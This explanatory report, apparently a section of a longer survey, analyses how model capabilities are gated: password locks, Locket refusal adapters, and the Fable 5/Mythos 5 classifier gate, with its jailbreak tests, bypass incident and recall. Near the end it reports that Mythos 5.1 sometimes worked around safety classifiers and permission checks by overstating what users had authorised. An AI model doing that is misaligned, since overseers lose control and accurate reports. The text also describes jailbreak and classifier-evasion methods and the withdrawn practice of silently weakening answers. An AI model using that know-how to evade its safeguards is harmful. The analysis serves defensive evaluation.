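Liu and colleagues tested security much less thoroughly. They only tried to guess the key, using ten random strings at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. But a vocabulary of more than 10,000 fragments allows over 10^40 keys of ten fragments, so a few random guesses were unlikely to work. They did not test jailbreaks or fine-tuning. The design also has a single fixed key and only two tiers of access. If a doctor passes the key on, the provider has to train a new one into the model.

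### Locket: refusal adapters for paid features

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) replaces the password with a check of what each customer has paid for. It is designed for a chatbot whose customers pay separately for features such as maths or writing database queries. The provider's software runs the check at login and locks the features the customer hasn't bought.

Each lock is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider attaches to an otherwise unchanged model. The researchers train the adapter to make the model refuse questions about a feature while leaving general conversation unchanged. During training, they also search for disturbances to the model's internal activity that would make it answer, and train the adapter so that the model refuses despite them. Attaching adapters takes about a second per session and does not slow the answers.

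Combining adapters causes a problem, because their effects add up until the model refuses everything. He and colleagues therefore limit the strength of the combination. Let ΔW_i be the change that adapter i makes to one layer of the model, and let ‖ΔW_i‖ be the most by which that change can amplify a signal. Whenever

‖ΔW_1 + … + ΔW_k‖ > τ · max ‖ΔW_i‖

they shrink the sum until the two sides are equal. The setting τ, between 0 and 1, trades firm locks against unwanted refusals.

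On models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the adapters reduced the score on locked features to zero in every combination of four features. Unlocked features lost at most 7 percentage points, though this largest loss was a quarter of Llama 3's maths score, which fell from 28% to 21%. He et al. attribute this to overlap, since the locked exam questions included mathematical ones. Dual-use skills are likely to overlap even more with harmless ones, as finding security flaws does with ordinary debugging.

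The researchers attacked the locks with four published jailbreak methods, using prompts they had prepared on an exact copy of the target model. The attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against these locks, compared with 12% to 97% of the time against password locks. The researchers counted any reply without typical refusal words as a success, even if the answer was wrong, so these rates don't measure how often the attacks recovered the hidden skill.

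These attacks targeted models with only one locked feature, and locking more features at once caused some problems. With six features locked, one model still answered 12% of the locked history questions correctly, compared with 54% originally. With seven locked, its score in philosophy, which was still unlocked, fell from 49% to 34%. On a 70-billion-weight model, He and colleagues tested up to three locks and found them effective, though the model's general knowledge score fell by 6 points.

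They also rebuilt the lock from *The Elicitation Game* for comparison. Locking maths with it lowered the model's general knowledge score from 53% to 38%. Adding a second lock, on database queries, largely undid the first, and the maths score returned to 38%, close to its original 40%. This can happen because each new lock of this kind requires retraining the model itself, a problem that separate adapters avoid.

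### When customers can fine-tune

*Locket* leaves fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumes that customers can only send prompts. For such a service, it is fairly strong evidence that a trained-in refusal can withstand known jailbreaks, at least for clearly separate subjects. It also removes the secret key, so customers can't pass one around, although they could still share an account.

A lock is less secure if the provider also sells fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues cite 2023 studies on how little fine-tuning it takes to undo safety training, including one on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had not released. A lock that withstands years of prompting may therefore fail after one small training job. Password locks and *SudoLM* are the most exposed, because the customer's training changes the same weights that contain the restriction.

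Screening the customer's training data for forbidden material would be relatively easy, but it would offer limited protection because other data can also undo the restriction. Greenblatt and colleagues restored skills with examples from other areas. An early version of the model by Finke and colleagues lost its restriction through training on unrelated text, so a customer could even remove a restriction by accident.

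Besides using classifiers, a provider could attach a refusal adapter after the customer's training, but He and colleagues did not test whether an adapter made for one model still works on a retrained copy. Adapters don't help once outsiders have the weights, because anyone with the weights can run *Locket*'s base model without an adapter. El Feghali and colleagues designed their key, which rearranges the weights, for that situation.

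## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: how classifiers split one model in two

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. Systems outside the weights control when the public can use the model's skills. The model itself is not trained to hide them, unlike a password-locked model.

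The developer can easily create further tiers by switching off one safeguard and leaving the others running. Anthropic planned, for example, to give selected biologists a version with the hacking safeguards but without the biology ones. Adding a tier this way requires no retraining, so it avoids the interference that He and colleagues found when they trained a second lock into the same weights.

### A cheap check on everything, a costlier one on little

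Running a capable classifier over every conversation would be expensive, so Anthropic checks for hacking in two stages. First, a probe scores the model's internal activity on all traffic. This is the same kind of simple readout that Vanagas and colleagues used to look for masked abilities. If the score is suspicious, the system sends the conversation to a trained classifier, which is itself a language model. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the request.

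Anthropic based this gate on an earlier one that its researchers had built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). As a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers at every word fragment. If ψ_t is the list at fragment t, the probe computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where W and b are learned from examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The higher the score z_t, the more harmful the conversation looks. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has to produce these numbers anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per fragment, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

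The researchers made two adjustments to the probe's training. First, they averaged its score over 16 fragments, because one odd word can make the score jump briefly. Second, they gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. This was needed because each label covers a whole conversation, and many harmful conversations begin innocently. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those openings as harmless, and it would learn to be unsure about every opening. Each adjustment reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it most.

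The classifier in the second stage reads the user's request and the model's answer together, since an answer can look innocent without the question. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a conversation a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. The final score is 0.65, which corresponds to an estimated 66% probability of harm. The classifier's score alone would correspond to 27%. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

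For a month, the researchers ran this system on traffic to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. That many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage because each one only triggers a second check.

To adapt the design to hacking, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers, AI systems that attack a safeguard to test it. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

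### What happens to a blocked request

If the system blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to the model through its programming interface, or API, receive a refusal by default, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how they can have another model answer automatically. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may refuse too.

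The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* notes that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never typed can also trigger a block.

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback also makes strict classifiers easier to justify, because a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer from a good model. The drop in quality is small for a question about vitamins, but it can be large for a professional biologist. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the unrestricted model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

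At launch, Anthropic treated requests about developing leading AI models differently from others. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to them without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash from researchers and developers began within hours. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise to switch such requests visibly to Opus 4.8. A hidden restriction may give attackers less to learn from, but honest users cannot tell it from a mistake. Password-locked models that imitate a weaker model have the same drawback.

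### The areas covered and the legitimate work affected

Fable 5's new classifiers covered four areas at launch:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model
- the development of leading AI models, for example the design of specialised chips or of systems that spread training over many computers

Anthropic reported that these safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5 in the rest. The 0.05% figure for Sonnet 4.5 isn't comparable because it counts individual requests. A session can contain many requests and counts as affected if any one of them is blocked.

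The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the weaker model the day after the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but virology remained restricted, so the virologist from the vaccine laboratory would still have received the weaker model's answer from the public product.

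In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
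| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false positives |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two rows its safety margin. A request must look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers, so a jailbreak that misleads them only slightly should unlock something fairly harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic wants to block searches for security flaws that other widely available models can't find, while allowing many searches for easier ones. This is a sensible way to limit what attackers gain, but it is hard to apply. A request to check code for flaws looks the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find, and the classifier may not be able to distinguish the two cases until the model has begun to find the flaw. Which searches should be blocked also changes whenever a competitor releases a better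 model.

### How much ability the gate withholds

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so blocking withholds roughly the difference in capability between that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic measured this difference on several hacking tests, running Mythos 5 without safeguards.

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
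| ExploitBench | Reach milestones on the way to controlling Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw without hints and cause at least a crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
| OSS-Fuzz, stricter standard | Also gain some ability to overwrite the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

The Firefox test consisted of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. It used the browser's JavaScript engine without the outer defences of a real browser, so a success would not have been enough to take over someone's computer. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely completed the exploit. The two models' results were much closer on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks.

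The gate therefore withholds much more skill at turning flaws into exploits than at reproducing known flaws, with skill at finding new flaws in between. Someone limited to Opus 4.8 already has a capable tool for finding weak points in software and mainly lacks reliable help with the last steps of an attack.

These scores are the two reference points for calculating the share of the gap recovered, with Opus 4.8 as the intended lower tier. Suppose an outsider got Fable 5 to score 4 points above Opus 4.8. The share would be 4 / 79.6, or about 5%, on the Firefox test. It would be 4 / 5.7, or about 70%, on CyberGym, although the outsider would have gained little of practical value. CyberGym is also a poor test for this purpose because chance alone can easily move a score by a point, nearly a fifth of the gap.

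The share should be close to zero for users who don't try to get around the safeguards. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the classifiers took effect consistently in all its tests. It did not publish separate hacking scores for Fable 5 with the fallback running. In another set of tests, Anthropic turned the fallback off and found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Opus 4.8's own safeguards may further reduce the help users get.

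### Before the classifiers step in

Anthropic also ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards switched on. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. A turn is one step in which the model writes something or uses a tool, and each episode could last up to 300 turns.

The stronger model could therefore do a good deal of work in the average of 27 turns before the flag. It might read the code, set up its tools and form an idea of where the flaw lies. Anthropic doesn't report how many milestones Fable 5 had reached by then, how much the number of turns varied, or what happened in the three episodes without a flag. It found no progress in the tests without fallback, which suggests that the early turns were mostly preparation. But a skilled person might be able to use a hunch that earns no points on a benchmark.

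The fallback model, Opus 4.8, might also do better when the stronger model has started the work than it would alone. When a block interrupts an answer that the API is sending piece by piece, Anthropic lets the fallback model continue from the text already written. If the developer has asked for the answer in one piece, the fallback model starts afresh. In long tasks, the results of earlier turns may also remain in the conversation.

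The comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 doesn't measure this kind of leakage. To test for it directly, one could let Fable 5 work until the flag, give everything it had produced to Opus 4.8, and compare the result with what Opus 4.8 produces alone. If the results were equal, the first 27 turns would be harmless in practice.

None of these episodes involved an attempt to avoid detection. They show that the classifiers detect openly offensive work, usually well before the turn limit, but not whether the classifiers would detect disguised work.

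### Attempts to break through

For most of its robustness tests, Anthropic used a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that two weaker models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had stopped the model, not that it lacked the skill.

Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself. Others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

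| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step misuse |
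| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The automated red-teamer was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It tried to get the target model to complete short hacking tasks, and when it was blocked, it could go back or start again. It succeeded on 57% of tasks against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards. Against Fable 5 it succeeded on 5%, which is the clearest evidence that the new safeguards are much stronger.

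The 5% is harder to interpret on its own. Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, so a success doesn't necessarily mean that anything dangerous got through. But Anthropic built this red-teamer while improving the classifiers, and trained the classifiers on attacks from automated systems, so they may do better against it than against an unfamiliar attacker. A stronger attacking model might also complete more of the tasks.

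Outsiders could earn bounties for successful jailbreaks. At launch, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Its system card shows that the public competition, which accounts for roughly that many hours, tested Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The classifier was the same as Fable 5's, but the probe had to be different because a probe reads the internal activity of one particular model. The private competition did target Fable 5, but it drew far fewer attempts because it was short and had strict entry requirements.

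Participants in both competitions also had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker might face neither limit. Results from an earlier gate, a two-stage version without a probe, suggest that such limits matter. Participants in a bounty on that gate found no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme later found one, though Cunningham and colleagues say it took substantial effort and automated tools.

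The AI Security Institute made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still working on its method when Anthropic published these interim findings, and thought the method might succeed with changes. It warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the period was short and the testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

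Another outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests it was sent, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is consistent with the institute's success within hours, because developers can train their classifiers against public jailbreaks, but a skilled team can develop new ones.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite the new safeguards. It had developed the jailbreak against an earlier version and needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version. It also completed several simpler tasks, using jailbreaks that did not work on other tasks. Its separate search for a universal jailbreak failed, though it got answers to some single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks. Two other firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of the tasks they attempted. 10a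 Labs spent about 20 hours trying.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a later independent study, found that automated attacks drew harmful answers in 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.28% of those on Fable 5.

### What a successful jailbreak would give the attacker

None of these tests measured how much of the gap was recovered. Weaker models can do the tasks, so completing one shows that somebody got past the safeguards, but not that they obtained skills beyond those of Opus 4.8. Nobody could have obtained the withheld skills in the tests on Opus 4.8, because that model doesn't have them. Even the Firefox exploit by Trajectory Labs came from a model that can sometimes write one without a jailbreak.

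To measure the share, testers would have to run the full Firefox test on Fable 5 using a jailbreak that works on it. A result near 8.8% would mean that the jailbreak was of little use for this task, and a result near 88.4% would mean that the gate had failed. Easier tasks were a reasonable choice for finding holes in the gate, since a failure on a harder task would have had two possible causes, but they don't measure the share.

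The share could be well below 1 even after a successful jailbreak, because evading a classifier can make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods on an older model, Claude Opus 4, using difficult four-choice science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about half of its ability above chance with the first method and about 15% with the second. The difference worried the researchers, who expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

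### Making attacks costly or preventing them

When Anthropic restricted the first model of this class in April 2026, it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic called the safeguards robust enough for general release but described a more modest goal. It thought universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

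Earlier experience supports the lower expectation. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). The institute's work also shows that safeguards can delay a jailbreak. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

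A simple calculation shows how delay can protect. Suppose an attacker needs h hours to find a jailbreak, at a cost of c per hour, and can then use it for d hours before the developer closes the gap. If each hour of use is worth v, the attack pays only when

v · d > c · h

As an invented example, a 50-hour search for a jailbreak at $100 an hour costs $5,000. If each hour of using the jailbreak is worth $200, it must keep working for more than 25 hours to be worth finding. Better classifiers increase the search time (h), while monitoring and quick repairs reduce the time the jailbreak keeps working (d). This is why Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, so it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

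The calculation also shows where the approach is weak. Attackers who share a jailbreak split the cost of finding it, while each gets the full benefit. Some attacks need to succeed only once and may be over before anyone notices. An attacker who isn't after money may not care about the cost.

The test results fit the modest goal better than the ambitious one. Experts got answers to single questions within hours, but they needed days for even partial success on longer tasks. No one had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June, although Amazon researchers had reported a narrower bypass within days of the launch. Anthropic again wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness was probably impossible, and that it wanted to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious users could exploit them.

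Classifiers also can't stop someone who steals the weights. Anthropic thought a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting access to the model's unrestricted biology skills if it tried hard, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were making this a priority.

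## Fable 5 after release: the bypass, the recall and the later versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from everyone that Friday, after the US government learned of a way past its safeguards. The model came back on 1 July with an improved classifier, and newer versions followed in September and November. The dispute over the recall was largely about whether someone who got past the classifiers would obtain any of the withheld abilities. The pre-release tests had shown how hard it was to get past the classifiers, but not what a person could do afterwards.

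### A hidden restriction, made visible after two days

The first safeguard to change covered AI development rather than hacking. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other AI developers, whose models might be as risky as Anthropic's but lack comparable safeguards. So it limited the model's help with a narrow set of engineering tasks, such as building the systems that feed text to a new model during its first training.

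In the first version of the restriction, Anthropic weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling the user. It did this by altering the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small set of additional weights, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in its long system card on launch day, but readers could not learn from the card which answers it affected.

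On 11 June, Anthropic revised the card to say that a visible switch to an Opus model had replaced the earlier approach. Testers can also measure the restriction now, by counting the switches and working out their effect.

### Why an order about foreign nationals took the model from everyone

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials in the US administration and, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, shared a report showing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's motives puzzled observers because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

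Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

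CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because it would have let in a French engineer working in Chicago and shut out an American on holiday in Paris. The government had in effect demanded a new capability tier defined by citizenship, and the only sure way for Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals was to exclude everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concludes that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have controls for checking users' nationality.

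Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. This order suggests that officials trusted a list of known organisations more than classifiers that had to handle every user.

### What the bypass gave away

The order did not explain the government's concern, so the government's side comes mainly from unnamed sources in Axios' report. They said Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. An administration official said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the recall would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access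 instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Anthropic's account became more detailed over time. On 12 June, it said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. By 30 June, it had gone through Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the report. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

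Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings warranted. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that any defender might ask, and the model had done what it was supposed to do. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that fifty-four security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, noting that other models, including Chinese ones, were equally able to spot insecure code. Neither source is entirely neutral, since Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and the signatories had lost a useful tool. But anyone with the report could check the central claim, that weaker models can do the same things.

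The two sides could both be right, because a safeguard can fail without giving users an ability it was meant to withhold. Amazon's researchers got answers that the classifiers should have blocked, so the safeguard failed in those cases. But if the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can do everything in the report, the researchers gained no ability beyond the lower tier, and the share of the gap recovered on those tasks is zero.

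Anthropic's evidence shows that the reported results needed no special ability, but it doesn't rule out that the technique could give users access to one.

The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, because the rules it published after the model's return list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic regards the case as borderline and the work as routine defence. That may be fair, since defenders often write a short demonstration to confirm that a flaw is real. Even so, the code was close to what the classifiers were meant to block.

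Testers could settle the matter by running a version of the Firefox test described earlier on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and comparing the score with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. They would have to use new flaws, because a model may remember published ones. They would also have to record which model wrote each answer, because an answer from the fallback model is not evidence about the stronger one. A score close to that of Mythos 5 would mean that the government had been right to worry, even if the original examples were harmless.

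The closest to independent evidence comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement covers how hard the safeguards are to bypass, but not how much capability a user gains by bypassing them.

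### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but Anthropic considers it too little to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the technique as Amazon described it and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles later variations.

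Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Even before the recall, users had complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

This cost comes from the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A simplified model shows how it works. Suppose that the classifier gives each request a danger score s and blocks everything that scores t or more. A jailbreak disguises the request so that its score falls by d. The classifier still blocks it if

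s − d ≥ t

If seriously harmful requests score h or higher, the classifier catches all of them as long as d is no larger than the safety margin, h − t.

For example, suppose harmful requests score 7 or more and the classifier blocks everything from 4 upwards, a margin of 3. Suppose also that a disguise lowers scores by 2. A request for ransomware drops from 8 to 6, and the classifier still blocks it. A request to find a simple flaw drops from 5 to 3 and gets through. The jailbreak has worked, but only on a request that Anthropic never considered very dangerous. In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

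A disguise that lowered scores by 4 would also let through some seriously harmful requests. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak narrow, rather than universal, if it unlocks only one dangerous behaviour. Real disguises don't lower every score by the same amount, so one that works on simple flaws may fail completely on ransomware, or the other way round. The size of the margin therefore can't guarantee that a minor jailbreak will stay minor.

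Anthropic can widen the margin by lowering t, but this also blocks every harmless request that scores between the new limit and the old one. Many of these requests come from programmers who are only debugging. The alternative is a more accurate classifier, which gives those requests lower scores and so blocks fewer harmless requests for the same protection. The later versions of Fable depended on such improvements.

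### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed standard for judging how serious Amazon's finding was. After the recall, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria for rating a jailbreak.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do as much | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
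| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted reporter keeps | It is already public |

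The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak receives the lowest level. Anthropic can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise the level when a single output is dangerous in itself, such as one that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software, or when it has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

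The first criterion depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same discovery today scores zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

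By this standard, Amazon's finding would also score zero if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. The draft therefore adopts Anthropic's position in the June dispute, that a bypass matters only to the extent that it gives attackers something new. This is a reasonable way to decide which reports are urgent, but it is less useful for judging whether a gate is reliable, because a technique that has so far produced only simple flaws may work on harder ones that nobody has tried. A jailbreak's rating can also fall because a competitor releases a better model, even though the gate is no stronger.

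### Version 5.1: new rules and new attacks

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released version 5.1, again as two products with the same weights. It also changed the rule on security flaws, so Fable 5.1 may look for them in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users usually receive. Defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

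A classifier can detect what kind of file is in the conversation, so this rule should be easier to apply than the earlier one, which depended on how hard a flaw was to find. The distinction is less helpful for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too.

Anthropic's capability tests suggest that the new permission adds little to what the public can already do. In OSS-Fuzz, where models must find flaws without hints, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5, which is publicly available, in 79.4%. The gap is much larger for writing exploits. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Blocked requests to Fable 5.1 still go to Opus 4.8, which had managed 8.8%, so the gate now withholds more capability than it did in June.

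It seems to have held about as well as before. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. Against the automated attacker used for Fable 5, the new version was comparably robust. Anthropic had changed the set of tasks and the grading, so it retested the older models as well. Outside testers also tried to break in:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
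|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, software flaws | An automated attacker on 24 scenarios | Flaws identified and some demonstrated, which the rules permit, but no working exploits |
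| Gray Swan, questions | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

Trajectory Labs' testers did produce four working exploits. In each case, they combined material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1 contributed only material that Anthropic's rules allow, and its safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim.

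Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, which would mean that nothing leaked. The obvious check would be to give the second model the same tasks and human help without any material from Fable 5.1. The tasks involved publicly known flaws, which makes Anthropic's view plausible but also makes the result a poor guide to what would happen with a flaw that only the stronger model understands.

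By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of its scale for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. But it had found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks while doing tasks for staff, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These incidents and some other lapses together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish its task, but safeguards that restrict capabilities still have to allow for the possibility that the model itself will try to bypass them.

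### When the fallback model is the weak point

Anthropic also tested version 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. This attack targets the user and isn't an attempt to obtain a forbidden skill, but the results still matter for gating because Anthropic left the classifiers and the fallback on, as they are for customers.

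paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post, draws attention to which model was answering when attacks succeeded. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. The stronger model answered the other 369 itself, and none of those attacks worked. In a test with a stronger attacker, the fallback took 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came from its answers, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 gave directly. When the models operated a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback model.

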